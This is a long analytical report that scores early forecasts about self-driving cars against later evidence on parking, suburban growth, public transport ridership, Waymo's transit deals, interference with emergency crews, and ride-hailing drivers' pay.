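San Francisco's Muni Funding Working Group, which brought together officials, labour representatives and outside advocates, blamed a shift to remote work for falling parking revenue and public transport ridership. Its meetings ended in March 2025, before most of Waymo's growth in the city. Since then, the SFMTA, which runs the city's buses and street parking, has planned for parking income to rise. It budgeted $280 million for the 2025–26 financial year and proposed $288 million and $296 million for the next two. These figures are what officials expect to collect, not what drivers have paid.

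The effect of robotaxis could easily be too small to detect in numbers of this size. If one in ten of Waymo's roughly 29,000 daily rides in the Bay Area replaced a drive whose driver would have paid the city $5 to park, the city would lose about $5.3 million a year. That is less than 2% of its parking revenue, and a modest return to the office would more than make up for it.

New buildings are just as hard to interpret. San Francisco had already removed its minimum parking requirements, as a planner explained in SPUR's *What Happens When You Eliminate Parking* (2020). A developer who builds flats there without a garage in 2026 may have concluded that residents will use Waymo, but could also have left out the garage without robotaxis. To isolate their effect, a researcher would have to compare similar buildings under the same rules, some inside Waymo's service area and some outside it.

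Ride-hailing offers a slightly longer record, but the best-known example is poor evidence. Fortune's *Yes, Uber Really Is Killing the Parking Business* (2018) reported that demand at Ace Parking, a San Diego company, had fallen as people switched to Uber and Lyft. The company's numbers appeared to be estimates and covered no stated period. An executive said declines were similar at its 750 operations around the country. A parking company should know its own customers, and people who want to drink would plausibly rather not drive to a bar, but that doesn't tell us much about parking at offices, shops or homes.

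### What less parking could do in San Francisco

Even if demand for parking fell, developers might not build on the freed land. Larco, Howell and colleagues, of the University of Oregon's Urbanism Next Center and the consultancy ECONorthwest, modelled this for San Francisco in *Potential Impacts of Autonomous Vehicle Deployment on Parking and Development* (2023). Waymo funded the study.

One study drew on earlier models of self-driving cars, whose results ranged from a 90% fall in parking demand to an increase. It assumed a range of falls, from 20% to 80%, and examined whether redeveloping particular plots in three areas would then be profitable. Streetsblog San Francisco's *AVs Probably Won’t Revolutionize Parking* describes the results.

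In the dense Mission and Western Addition neighborhoods, redevelopment was already financially feasible without a fall in parking demand. Parking was scarce, plots were small, and the obstacles to building were political. Around the Stonestown shopping mall, where more people drive, a 40% fall in parking demand would make room for 3,680 new homes, and a 60% fall would make room for 5,600 or more.

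The Stonestown figures assume a fall in parking, so they are not evidence that robotaxis will reduce it. Larco and colleagues doubted that parking would be easy to reduce. Urbanism Next's summary of the report lists four conditions for a large reduction: people share the cars instead of owning them, strangers ride together, the service covers the whole metropolitan area, and it complements high-capacity public transport. Most Uber and Lyft customers have declined to pool even at a discount, and Waymo doesn't cover the whole Bay Area.

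Larco told Streetsblog that most of the need for parking in San Francisco comes from people who drive in from outside the city, so it matters where robotaxis operate. A Mission resident who takes a Waymo to dinner may free one space for an evening, but a commuter from a distant suburb with no robotaxis still needs one all day. The sponsor would presumably have preferred a more encouraging answer, so the funding is little reason to distrust these doubts.

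### How the parking forecasts score

The study by Larco and colleagues came out too late to qualify for scoring, but the two estimates from 2015 do qualify.

| Part | Shared fleet (Zhang and colleagues) | Verdict | National estimate (Bertoncello and Wee) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | About 2% of the market uses shared self-driving cars | Condition not met | Self-driving cars are the main means of transport | Condition not met |
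| Direction | Users need less parking | No data | The country needs less parking | Condition not met |
| Size | Up to 90% less for users | Condition not met | More than 5.7 billion square metres less | Condition not met |
| Date | None given | Blank | 2050 | No data |
| Mechanism | A car goes to its next rider instead of parking | Right | Cars park closer together and people own fewer | Condition not met |

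Waymo's use in San Francisco may not be far from the 2% adoption rate in Zhang and colleagues' study. The city's 800,000 or so residents make perhaps 2.5 million trips a day, so Waymo's share would be a little over 1% if all of its Bay Area rides were in the city. But taking an occasional Waymo is different from relying on shared cars, and the study's 90% reduction in parking demand applies only to people who have adopted the system. The mechanism counts as right because robotaxis do leave to serve other customers, although they also park in depots and on residential streets.

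### Cheaper time and longer commutes

Smith's point that easier travel leads to more driving also applies to where people live. Homes further from work are usually cheaper, and a self-driving car would make the longer commute less of a burden.

For example, a woman lives 20 minutes from her office. Moving to a similar house 45 minutes away would save her $4,000 a year in housing costs. It would also add 50 minutes and 40 miles to her daily return journey, or about 192 hours and 9,200 miles over 230 working days. She counts each hour of driving as a $15 cost, and petrol and wear cost her 20 cents a mile. Suppose she would mind the time half as much if she didn't have to drive.

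| How she commutes | Extra cost of time per year | Extra cost of car or fares per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives herself | $2,875 | $1,840 | $4,715 |
| Rides in her own self-driving car | $1,438 | $1,840 | $3,278 |
| Takes a robotaxi at $1 a mile | $1,438 | $9,200 | $10,638 |
| Drives herself, but only two days a week | $1,150 | $736 | $1,886 |

For a commuter who has to drive, a longer commute can outweigh the savings from moving farther out. If she owns a self-driving car, the same move can benefit her. Robotaxis discourage the move, even at fares well below today's, because she pays for every mile. Forecasts of suburban growth therefore depend mostly on people owning self-driving cars.

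Working from home three days a week gives a commuter more reason to move further out than a self-driving car would. This makes recent growth at the edge of cities hard to interpret. If people have moved further out since 2020, it may be because they commute less often rather than because of a robotaxi service in the city centre.

### RAND's guide and the Seattle model

Anderson and colleagues made the same argument in their guide for RAND but did not estimate the growth. They compared the arrival of self-driving cars to the original spread of the car, which had produced the suburbs, and thought easier travel could lead to more scattered, low-density building around metropolitan areas. If their parking forecast also held, a region would have a denser centre and a wider fringe.

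*Using an Activity-Based Model to Explore the Potential Impacts of Automated Vehicles* (Childress, Nichols and colleagues, 2015) estimated how self-driving cars might change travel in the Seattle region. It used the region's own planning model, an activity-based model that simulates how the people in each household spend their day, including where they go, when they leave and how they travel. The researchers changed some of the model's assumptions to represent self-driving cars in four scenarios.

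| Scenario | What changes | Vehicle miles travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother traffic | Major roads carry 30% more cars | +3.6% |
| Some travellers benefit | As above, and time in the car counts for 65% as much among people who value their time most highly | +5.0% |
| Every private car drives itself | Roads carry 30% more, time counts for 65% as much for everyone, and parking costs half as much | +19.6% |
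| Every car is a shared one | Travellers pay $1.65 for each mile | −35.4% |

The last two rows differ in the same way as those in the commuter's table. People travel further when they own the cars, because each mile costs them little, and much less when they pay by the mile. Less burdensome travel time doesn't explain the whole 19.6%, since that scenario also includes faster roads and cheaper parking.

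Childress and colleagues assumed that households would stay where they already lived. Their results show a stronger incentive to travel, and perhaps to move, but do not predict how many people would move. If some did, driving could increase by more than 19.6%, because longer commutes would add to the extra trips.

### Why robotaxis hardly test this forecast

The limited area that robotaxis serve, like their fares, makes the forecast hard to test. Planning Magazine gives Waymo's coverage of greater Phoenix as about 315 square miles. A circle of that size has a radius of ten miles, so people can't live 30 miles from the centre and commute by Waymo. Waymo is expanding outwards, but slowly compared with how far a commuter might move. The October 2026 expansion that Lambert reported added nearly 250 square miles across five areas, an average of about 50 each. Another 50 square miles would push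 the edge of the Phoenix circle out by less than a mile.

The freeway suspension that began in November 2026 makes long commutes even less practical. A trip that takes 45 minutes by freeway could take well over an hour on ordinary streets.

Land use also changes slowly, over decades by Hall's estimate. People who wanted to live further out because of a new service would normally wait until they were ready to move. Developers would then need to notice the demand, get permission and build. Most cities with robotaxis have had them for less than two years, so the absence of visible sprawl around them is unsurprising.

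### Can people buy a self-driving car?

Families can't buy Waymo's robotaxis. *Regulating Robotaxis* noted in April 2026 that the company deploys its vehicles only in fleets. Tesla, by contrast, already sells cars to the public and also runs robotaxis. Li and Zardini (2026), in *To Own or Not to Own?*, report that Tesla has begun inviting customers to order its robotaxi and aims to let owners add their cars to its ride network. In November 2026, they still described on-demand sharing of private self-driving cars as something manufacturers were preparing for.

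Carmakers have made more progress with conditional automation, in which the car drives itself in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, but a person in the driver's seat has to take over when asked. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that even this was only slowly reaching the market in 2025. A commuter in such a car may be able to read an email in a traffic jam, but she can't sleep all the way to work or send the car home, and the forecasts depend on those abilities.

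Bertoncello and Wee estimated in 2015 that full self-driving would free as much as 50 minutes a day per user. Americans spend an average of 58.6 minutes a day travelling by vehicle, some of it as passengers, according to a figure Li and Zardini cite, so 50 minutes is plausible as an upper limit. Few people would use all of that time well, because reading makes some passengers sick and many car trips are too short for work or sleep.

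If owners could rent out their cars during the day, the effect on parking would be harder to predict. A car that carries paying passengers while its owner is at work doesn't need a space at the office. But in Li and Zardini's model, rental income can also lead more people to buy a car, which could increase the total number of cars and the spaces they need at night.

### A week with a chauffeur

In the closest thing to a test of private self-driving cars, Harb, Xiao and colleagues gave participants in the San Francisco Bay Area 60 hours of free chauffeur service to use within seven days (*Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2018). The chauffeur could drive them anywhere or run errands without them, as a self-driving car might. The researchers tracked each person's travel during that week, the week before and the week after.

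Vehicle miles travelled rose by 83% in the chauffeur week. People took more trips, especially long trips and evening trips, and the chauffeur drove a substantial share of the distance with no participant in the car.

The study had only 13 participants, a mix of young adults, families and retired people, so one person's long weekend drive could noticeably change the result. Participants also had the free chauffeur for only a week, and might have saved up errands for it or visited friends they had been meaning to see for months. A family that owned a self-driving car would have years to get used to it, and might travel less once the novelty had gone.

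Harb and colleagues repeated the method in a larger experiment with 43 households in the Sacramento area. *Glimpse of the Future* (2022) reported that vehicle miles travelled rose by 60%, a smaller increase than in the earlier experiment. More than half of the increase came from trips with nobody from the household aboard. Both experiments support the idea that people travel more when they don't have to drive. How much more a typical owner would travel is much less certain, and 60% is probably too high for the reasons given above.

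A week with a chauffeur is too short to make anyone move house. The experiments can therefore test whether people will accept more travel, which is the first step of the argument about suburban growth, but not whether they would then choose to live further away.

### How the suburban growth forecasts score

| Forecast | Condition | Expected effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues (RAND) | Self-driving makes long journeys less of a burden for car owners | More low-density building around cities | Condition not met |
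| Childress and colleagues, private cars | Every private car in the Seattle region drives itself | About 20% more driving | Condition not met |
| Childress and colleagues, shared cars | Every car is shared and costs $1.65 a mile | About 35% less driving | Condition not met |

Neither source gives a date by which these effects should appear, so neither forecast can be called late. As a useful early test, researchers could follow the first families to own cars that need no supervision. When those families next move house, researchers could compare the change in their commutes with that of similar families who still drive. They would need to record how often each person works from home, since that could easily affect commutes more than the cars do.

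## Public transport

Forecasters disagreed about whether self-driving cars would help or harm public transport because they disagreed about how people would use them. Someone who moved to a distant suburb could take a cheap self-driving car the few miles to the station and still commute by train, or she could stay in the car all the way to the office.

### Feeder or replacement

In the optimistic scenario, self-driving cars bring passengers to trains and busy bus routes, and replace buses that run nearly empty. Chase's heaven scenario comes close, since subways keep running in the densest places and shared cars handle much of the rest. The International Transport Forum's Lisbon model went further and replaced every bus with shared cars. Its simulated passengers took the metro only when it served both ends of their trip well, so none of them took a car to the station. Forecasts from those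 years of how many people would take a car to the station are hard to find.

The rival forecast was that self-driving cars would make much of public transport unnecessary. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued this when few regional plans mentioned the cars. It expected them to be on the market within ten years and probably to become a dominant form of travel within 20. It criticised planners for proposing "obsolete technologies such as streetcars, light rail, and subways". Uber's share-offering documents later described a similar ambition for its own service, which was to replace private cars and public transportation "one use case at a time" (quoted in 48 Hills, 2024).

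Forecasts that passengers would switch to self-driving cars should be judged separately from forecasts that governments would lose interest in public transport, because either could happen without the other. For example, a council that cancels a tram line in 2026 because it expects cheap robotaxis in 2036 has harmed public transport before any passenger has switched.

### Why planners left the cars out

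In the United States, regional bodies called metropolitan planning organizations decide which roads and rail lines to build. Federal law requires them to plan 20 years ahead. In *When Autonomous Cars Take to the Road* (2015), Erick Guerra, a planning professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told other planners that self-driving cars would probably arrive within that period. He also checked whether the organizations had included them in their plans.

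Guerra read the plans that the 25 largest organizations had in place in spring 2014, and interviewed planners. According to Government Technology, only the Philadelphia region's plan mentioned self-driving cars, in a sidebar about how uncertain the technology was. But the planners he interviewed were watching the technology closely, according to PennDesign, Guerra's school.

According to Second Wave Media's *Are urban planners ready for driverless cars?*, urban planners mostly accepted that the cars would change cities, but didn't know how, or what the changes would mean for big investments already under way. A new rail line is a better investment if self-driving cars will bring passengers to it and a worse one if they will replace it, so a planner who can't tell which forecast is right has no reason to change the plan.

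Planners later paid slightly more attention. *Emerging Approaches to Autonomous Vehicles in Transportation Policy and Planning* covers 52 planning organizations. Most only mentioned the main issues and stressed the uncertainty, while 12 had developed policies.

### Which trips Uber and Lyft replaced

The best evidence on which forecast is right comes from ride-hailing. Between November 2018 and November 2019, a survey tracked residents of the San Francisco Bay Area, San Diego, and Los Angeles and Orange counties for a week each, mainly through a phone app. For each Uber or Lyft ride, participants said how they would have travelled if such services "did not exist at all". *Barriers to Reducing the Carbon Footprint of Transportation Part 1* (Giller, Compostella and colleagues, 2024) analysed the answers for 7,333 rides, taken by 2,458 people according to UC Davis, the researchers' university.

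Asked what they would have done without the ride, passengers most often named public transport, at about 30% of rides. Public transport, walking, cycling and carpooling together accounted for 47%. For another 5.8% of rides, the passenger would have stayed at home (induced travel). So a little over half of the rides replaced a greener way of travelling or added a trip.

Giller and colleagues also modelled how the answers varied with the passenger and the trip. Rides were more likely to have replaced public transport if the passenger had no car at home or had booked a pooled ride. Longer rides were less likely to have replaced it.

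The 30% figure depends a good deal on the sample. More than 62% of the surveys came from the Bay Area, according to Streetsblog California's *Half of Uber, Lyft Trips Replace More Sustainable Options*, and public transport there is unusually good by American standards. The researchers also analyzed commuters separately, adding Sacramento and using weights to correct for the survey's deliberate oversampling of ride-hailing trips. In that analysis, public transport fell to 21% and taxis came first at 28%. *Substitution or Complement?* (2025) cites two other surveys with similar results, one that found a 33% share for public transport in San Francisco and one by Henao that found 22% in Denver.

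In the commuter analysis, only about 3% of ride-hailing trips connected directly to public transport, while roughly seven times as many replaced a public transport trip. Henao's figure for connecting trips in Denver was 1%. Not all of these trips brought in new passengers, because someone who takes an Uber to the station instead of the bus was already using public transport.

An earlier UC Davis study of major American cities found that people used public transport 6% less on average after they took up ride-hailing. Ride-hailing appeared to reduce bus travel but complement commuter rail. This makes sense because a car is a close substitute for a two-mile bus ride but a slow and expensive one for a 40-mile train journey at rush hour.

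Surveys of single rides can overstate how much ride-hailing harms public transport. They miss people like the woman in Hall's example, who could sell her car because of ride-hailing and now mostly takes public transport. Studies of total ridership should capture such changes, but their results conflict. Giller and colleagues cite one study, by Hall and colleagues (2018), that found ride-hailing complemented public transport, and another, by Graehler and colleagues (2019), that found it reduced ridership.

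### What is known about robotaxi passengers

There is less evidence on robotaxis, and much of it comes from Waymo. The company's *Introducing transit rewards* (2026) reports that more than half of Waymo riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix use public transport. In an earlier company survey, 36% of San Francisco riders said they used Waymo to connect to public transport, according to Government Technology's *Where is Waymo giving a $3 credit to riders*.

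Both figures count people, not rides. Someone who took 50 Waymo rides in a year, including one to a station, could truthfully say yes. If the 36% who said yes rode as often as everyone else and took one ride in ten to or from public transport, fewer than 4% of all rides would be connections, about the same as for Uber and Lyft.

The fact that Waymo's riders use public transport does not show that Waymo helps it, because people who often take the bus have the most bus trips to replace. In the UC Davis commuter analysis, people who mainly used public transport or walked would otherwise have made 39% of their ride-hailing trips by public transport, compared with 5% for people who usually drove alone.

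Where people ride robotaxis also gives some reason to expect them to replace public transport trips. *Examining the determinants of robotaxi demand in San Francisco* (2025) combines ride counts from September 2023 to August 2024 with neighbourhood data. Demand was higher in walkable areas with many jobs and lower in areas officially classified as disadvantaged. Dense, walkable districts usually have the best bus and rail service, whereas robotaxis would be most useful for taking people to stops and stations where service is sparse. But many people want to go to these dense districts anyway, so this pattern can't show which trips the robotaxis replaced.

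### Why ridership totals can't settle it

By a rough calculation, Waymo's effect on San Francisco's buses and trams would be small. Waymo provides about 29,000 rides a day in the Bay Area. If 30% of them replaced public transport, operators would lose 8,700 trips a day. Muni, the city's main operator, has roughly half a million boardings on a weekday, so even losing all of those trips would reduce its ridership by only about 2%.

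Public transport has probably lost fewer riders to Waymo than the UC Davis survey suggests. The researchers asked people to imagine having no ride-hailing at all, but without Waymo, many of its passengers would take an Uber. Those passengers had already switched from the bus to ride-hailing, so Waymo didn't take them from public transport.

A 2% effect on ridership is easy to miss even in normal times, and the pandemic has made it harder to detect. Ridership collapsed in 2020, and its recovery has depended on how often people go to the office and how much service agencies can afford to run. For example, if Muni's ridership grew by 5% in the year after Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in mid-2024, but would have grown by 7% without Waymo, a chart would still show buses and robotaxis growing together. The Bay Area also introduced tap-to-pay fares and transfer discounts in December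 2025, which should have attracted passengers regardless of robotaxis.

The effect of robotaxis on transit ridership is also hard to measure in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Waymo opened in the Phoenix suburbs during the pandemic, when ridership was already extremely low, so a comparison with the year before would give little evidence of that effect. In Los Angeles, Waymo covers only part of the county, so countywide totals mix areas with and without robotaxis.

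Researchers could learn more from interruptions in Waymo's service, such as its two freeway suspensions in 2026. If Waymo had been taking passengers from regional trains, ridership at stations inside its service area should have risen during the suspensions relative to similar stations outside it.

### Waymo's deals with transit agencies

Transit agencies began working with Waymo before it had many customers. In a federally funded trial that began in 2019, the Phoenix agency Valley Metro offered Waymo rides to older and disabled passengers. The passengers preferred these rides to ordinary taxis and ride-hailing, according to METRO Magazine's *Riders Prefer AV Technology, New Study Shows* (2021). Agencies often provide such passengers with individual rides already, so robotaxis can provide those rides without drawing passengers away from buses.

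Later schemes tried to encourage passengers to connect with public transport. In autumn 2024, Waymo gave San Francisco passengers a $3 credit for riding to certain stations, without checking whether they caught a train. IoT World Today's *Waymo Riders to Get $3 Credit for Public Transit Trips* reports that the local operators knew about the scheme but took no part in it. Waymo (2025) then announced a two-month version in Los Angeles. The city's Mobility Wallet programme, which gives low-income residents money for transport, also added a Waymo discount, though LAist reports it was only 20% off two rides.

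Waymo announced its largest scheme in September 2026 and is offering it to its own employees first. Passengers get $2.85 in credit, the price of a San Francisco bus ride, when they use the same linked Visa card to pay for a Waymo and a public transport trip within two hours of each other. The scheme covers 27 Bay Area agencies. Waymo is also leasing 40 parking spaces at Caltrain commuter rail stations so that its cars can wait there for passengers.

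The two-hour rule can reward people for replacing public transport as well as for connecting to it. Someone who takes the bus to a quick dinner and a Waymo home 90 minutes later earns the credit, although the Waymo replaced a bus ride. The discount is also small. *Advocates Skeptical About Waymo's 'Transit Rewards' Program* (Rudick, 2026) quotes the San Francisco campaigner Cyrus Hall, who estimates that a ride to Caltrain costs about $15–20, so the credit takes 14–19% off one ride. The station parking looks more promising, because it cuts waiting times where ride-hailing seems to complement public transport best. Caltrain says it will evaluate whether connections improve.

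Public agencies can also run the cars themselves. Hamburg's transit operator leads a project with up to 20 self-driving vans, which passengers can book in the transit authority's app (Popa, *Waymo will pay riders $2.85 to also take public transport*, 2026). The operator can then choose where the vans connect with its trains, whereas Waymo earns more if the passenger stays in the car. Some agencies are wary of robotaxis. San Diego's transit board protested to state regulators before Waymo opened there and asked for some local control (The Star, *Robotaxis could see ‘public backlash’ amid job loss fears, study says*, 2026).

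### How many people fit in a lane

The main argument against replacing public transport in big cities with self-driving cars is that a self-driving car takes up as much space as any other car. Jarrett Walker, a public transport consultant, makes this argument in *The “Waymo Will Make Transit Obsolete” Argument* (2026), saying that a dense city's basic problem is sharing limited space. He was replying to a social media post, apparently by an engineer who works on Tesla's self-driving technology.

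The table illustrates this for one lane of a city street with traffic lights, assuming that 800 cars an hour can get through and that a busy bus carries 50 people. The figure of 1.4 passengers per robotaxi comes from Waymo's California filings, and the 30% increase in road capacity is what the Seattle modellers assumed for major roads.

| What uses the lane | Vehicles per hour | People in each | People per hour |
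|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis with one booking each | 800 | 1.4 | 1,120 |
| The same, with 30% more cars in the lane | 1,040 | 1.4 | 1,456 |
| Pooled robotaxis | 800 | 4 | 3,200 |
| A bus every five minutes | 12 | 50 | 600 |
| A bus every minute | 60 | 50 | 3,000 |

On a very busy route, buses carry more than twice as many people as robotaxis that take one booking at a time, even if automation lets the cars drive closer together. The real gap would be wider, because the table doesn't count robotaxis driving empty. Pooled robotaxis could match the buses if enough people were willing to share them to keep them well filled.

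A bus every five minutes moves fewer people than a lane full of cars, so it may not justify its own lane, but it is still worth running in a shared one. If each bus takes up as much room as two cars, 12 buses an hour displace 24 cars. The lane then carries about 1,690 people an hour (776 cars with 1.4 people each, plus 600 bus passengers) instead of 1,120.

### Could robotaxis replace the quiet routes?

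The case for replacing buses with robotaxis is much stronger where buses are nearly empty, as they are in many American suburbs. Suppose a bus costs $150 an hour to run. With 40 passengers an hour, each trip costs $3.75, but with eight it costs $18.75. A four-mile robotaxi ride at $1 a mile would cost $4. An agency carrying eight passengers an hour could pay for their whole ride and still save most of the money, and the passengers would get a car at the door instead of a bus once an hour. Road space hardly matters because so few people are travelling.

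Walker accepts that this argument appeals to people who see empty buses go by, but he doubts that low fares are coming soon. He cites an estimate by the news site Electrek that a Tesla robotaxi in New York might cost $0.66 a mile, against $0.34 for public transport. New York is a poor test of the claim about quiet routes, though, because its trains and buses are so full. He argues more convincingly that Waymo still costs about as much as Uber or a little more. At $20 a ride, a robotaxi costs more per passenger than even the bus with eight passengers an hour.

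He also points out that robotaxi companies are starting in big cities and leaving small towns and rural areas until last. Freeways would still jam if everyone crossed a large suburban region by car. People who lost their bus might buy a car or ask for lifts, and a parent who drives a child to and from school makes twice as many car trips as the child would make alone.

Automation could also make buses cheaper, and an agency that no longer paid drivers could run smaller buses more often. Guerra (2015), in *New Research*, expected self-driving buses as well as cars. Lorinc, in *Robotaxis raise complex questions about safety, climate, and transit*, reports that Newell Arnerich, the mayor of Danville, California, hopes for small self-driving buses that people can hail from anywhere. Walker seems right about dense cities, but the replacement forecast could well come true on quiet suburban routes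 if fares fall far enough.

### Scoring the two forecasts

| Forecast | Verdict for self-driving cars | What ride-hailing suggests |
|---|---|---|
| They bring more passengers to public transport | No data | Possible for commuter rail, but only about 3% of rides connect |
| They take passengers from public transport | No data | Probably right, especially for buses |
| Shared cars replace all of a city's buses (International Transport Forum) | Condition not met | Little, because no city has tried it |
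| Public transport loses money and political support | No data | Lost fares could matter if the service grew much larger |

Losing passengers could in theory start a spiral, in which lower fare income leads to service cuts that drive away more passengers. There are too few robotaxis to cause this yet. If Bay Area agencies lost $2.85 in fares for each of the 8,700 daily trips in the earlier calculation, they would lose about $9 million a year, or about 3% of what San Francisco alone expected to collect from parking in 2025–26.

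Politicians could withdraw support much sooner, because they only have to believe that robotaxis will replace the bus. Hall suspects that Waymo's rewards scheme will give them an excuse to neglect public transport, and Walker says more people in the United States and Canada now openly argue for letting it decline. So far, neither is evidence that budgets have been cut. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, has called the idea that self-driving cars will replace public transport "false". Support also looks strong in Europe, where 83% of adults polled in nine capitals wanted more and better rail, tram and metro services (Moran, 2026, *City dwellers are ambivalent about robotaxis*). But most of those people have never lived with a large robotaxi service, and their views could change once they do.

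## Effects the early forecasts missed or underrated

Even if every claim in a forecast is right, a city that relies on it can still be unprepared for an effect the forecast left out. Grading the claims as right or wrong doesn't reveal such omissions, so finding them takes a separate check.

### How to check for omissions

We start with effects that cities and residents report now, then search the forecasts of 2010 to 2015 for each one under several names, since an author worried about fire engines may have written "emergency vehicles" or "first responders". An effect is "absent" if the author never names it, "in passing" if the author names it without explaining its causes or consequences, and "developed" if the author explains it.

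Leaving out police cameras isn't a fault in a simulation of fleet size, though it might be in a general guide for policymakers. Checking whether a forecast mentioned an effect also favours long documents. A report that lists 200 possible effects with a line on each will rarely omit one, so passing mentions deserve little credit. It is hard to establish that no forecast mentioned an effect, because one obscure conference paper may have done so. The judgements here are provisional because they rest on the better-known forecasts.

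### Fire engines and police officers

San Francisco's fire department has 31 internal reports about self-driving cars, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). Mariano Elias of the department said that Waymos had detected sirens and stopped nose to nose with fire engines. Firefighters can scan a code on the car to report the problem, but he said this works only some of the time. Larger failures have also blocked ordinary traffic. Mass Transit reports that power cuts in December 2025 left hundreds of Waymos stuck at San Francisco junctions without working traffic lights. On the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, several Waymos ran out of battery and had to be towed.

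The 31 reports include only the cases that an officer wrote up. They are very few compared with the 1.5 million rides that Hubbard counts in California for September 2026 alone, but that comparison doesn't show how many emergency runs the cars delayed, for how long, or how often human drivers do the same.

In a July 2026 letter to developers, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars entering emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*). In the same letter, NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

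Texas and California have responded with new rules. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) reports that California will penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Shorter delays can also be serious at a fire, but the California rule will miss most of them.

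Police officers have a related problem when they direct traffic by hand. Viktoriya Wise, head of streets at San Francisco's transport agency, told Planning Magazine that robotaxis had driven around police at lane closures and failed to recognise signals during a motorcade. Officers had to park a motorcycle in front of each car to hold it, which she called "an unsafe and costly workaround". Waymo says it has made great progress on hand signals. But in November 2026, a video showed one of its cars in San Francisco trying to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Woodard (2026), in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*).

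The fleet simulations couldn't have produced either problem, because their cars never stalled in the road and their streets had no fire engines or police officers. None of the best-known prose forecasts treated blocked emergency crews as a main effect. Engineers knew that the cars could miss police hand signals. In 2014 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving project, agreed in an interview with MIT Technology Review that its car wouldn't spot an officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop. But people treated this as a bug for Google to fix and didn't ask what police would do if companies launched a service before fixing it.

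Officials were also late to study how first responders deal with these cars. The Texas-sponsored *Identification of Needs and Strategies for First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, from the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, began only in September 2023, the year robotaxis started carrying paying passengers in Austin.

### Vandalism and camera footage

Some San Franciscans immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people set several Waymo cars on fire in downtown Los Angeles, and the company suspended service in the area.

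Like Waymo's freeway suspensions, this gave residents a reason to keep their own cars. *Regulating Robotaxis* proposes that regulators require companies to keep a fleet large enough for emergencies, but a large fleet doesn't help if the company withdraws the cars to protect them. Neither the fleet simulations nor Chase's two scenarios include vandalism.

Robotaxis also film the street as they drive. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that police in San Francisco and the Phoenix area had used search warrants to get footage from self-driving cars. Smith and Wansley warn that people in public may face more surveillance if companies use or share sensor data for purposes other than driving. A count of police requests would show how often police seek this footage.

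Legal scholars anticipated the general problem of surveillance, but travel forecasters mostly ignored it. Dorothy Glancy's 2012 article *Privacy in Autonomous Vehicles*, published in the same law review as Smith's warning about extra driving, discusses surveillance at length. Her main concern was the people using the cars, but the footage also shows passers-by who never agreed to be filmed.

### Teenagers and people who can't drive

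Forecasters did much better at anticipating the effects on people who can't drive. RAND's 2014 guide listed mobility for people who are blind, disabled or too young to drive among the main benefits of full self-driving. Schoettle and Sivak left such people out of their estimate of household cars, but acknowledged the omission. How large this benefit has been is still an open question.

Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind told Planning Magazine that ride-hailing drivers often refuse her because of her guide dog. In 2025, at almost 37, she rode in a self-driving car and was alone in a vehicle for the first time. But a robotaxi has no driver to help a passenger into the seat or fold a wheelchair. Smith and Wansley point out that disabled people who need this help could be worse off if robotaxis replace public transport, which must meet stricter accessibility rules.

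Herger describes a pilot in Phoenix in the summer of 2026 that followed 30 teenagers aged 14 to 17 who needed to get to summer jobs. Half received free Waymo rides and took about 36 each, while the others arranged their own transport. Stress about transport fell by half among those given rides and didn't change among the rest. A foundation and the institute that designed the pilot paid for it, and Waymo supplied trip data but no money.

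The study compared free rides with no free rides, so a free taxi with a human driver might have helped just as much. The results are also weak evidence of demand at normal fares. Teenage use depends on regulators too, since California bars Waymo from carrying unaccompanied minors.

Forecasters also expected older people to benefit, but Batur and Pendyala's survey found that hardly any had ridden in a self-driving car. Nobody seems to have published the share of robotaxi passengers who can't drive. Forecasters named the right groups, but there is no good measure yet of how much more these people travel.

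### Drivers' work

Early forecasters did anticipate the threat to drivers' jobs. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that computers could do the work of taxi drivers and chauffeurs at 89%, perhaps within a decade or two. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said in 2014 that once there was "no other dude in the car", meaning the driver, rides would cost less than owning a car.

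The best data on what has happened so far come from Gridwise Analytics (2026), a company that collects drivers' trip and pay records. It compared five robotaxi cities (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco) with the country as a whole. Human drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32% over a year in those cities and by 2.56% nationally. For a driver who normally makes two trips an hour, the difference is about one trip every 18 hours.

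The table shows how gross hourly pay changed. The earlier figures come from The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay*, and the later ones come from Avedian's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Cut Into Rideshare Trips*. Both use Gridwise's records.

| Area | Year to July 2025 | Year to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% |
| Austin | −5.3% | Not among the cities with a fall |
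| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% |
| National | +1.0% | +1.8% |

Pay did worse in these cities than nationally, but robotaxis may not be the reason. Robotaxi companies chose these cities, which may differ from the rest of the country in tourism, local employment or the number of new Uber drivers. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* acknowledges that comparing markets can't separate the effect of robotaxis from the effects of other factors.

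Hourly figures can also leave out job losses completely. Suppose 100 drivers make 200 trips an hour between them, and robotaxis take 20 of those trips. If ten drivers quit, the other 90 still average two trips an hour each, the same as before, even though ten people have lost their work.

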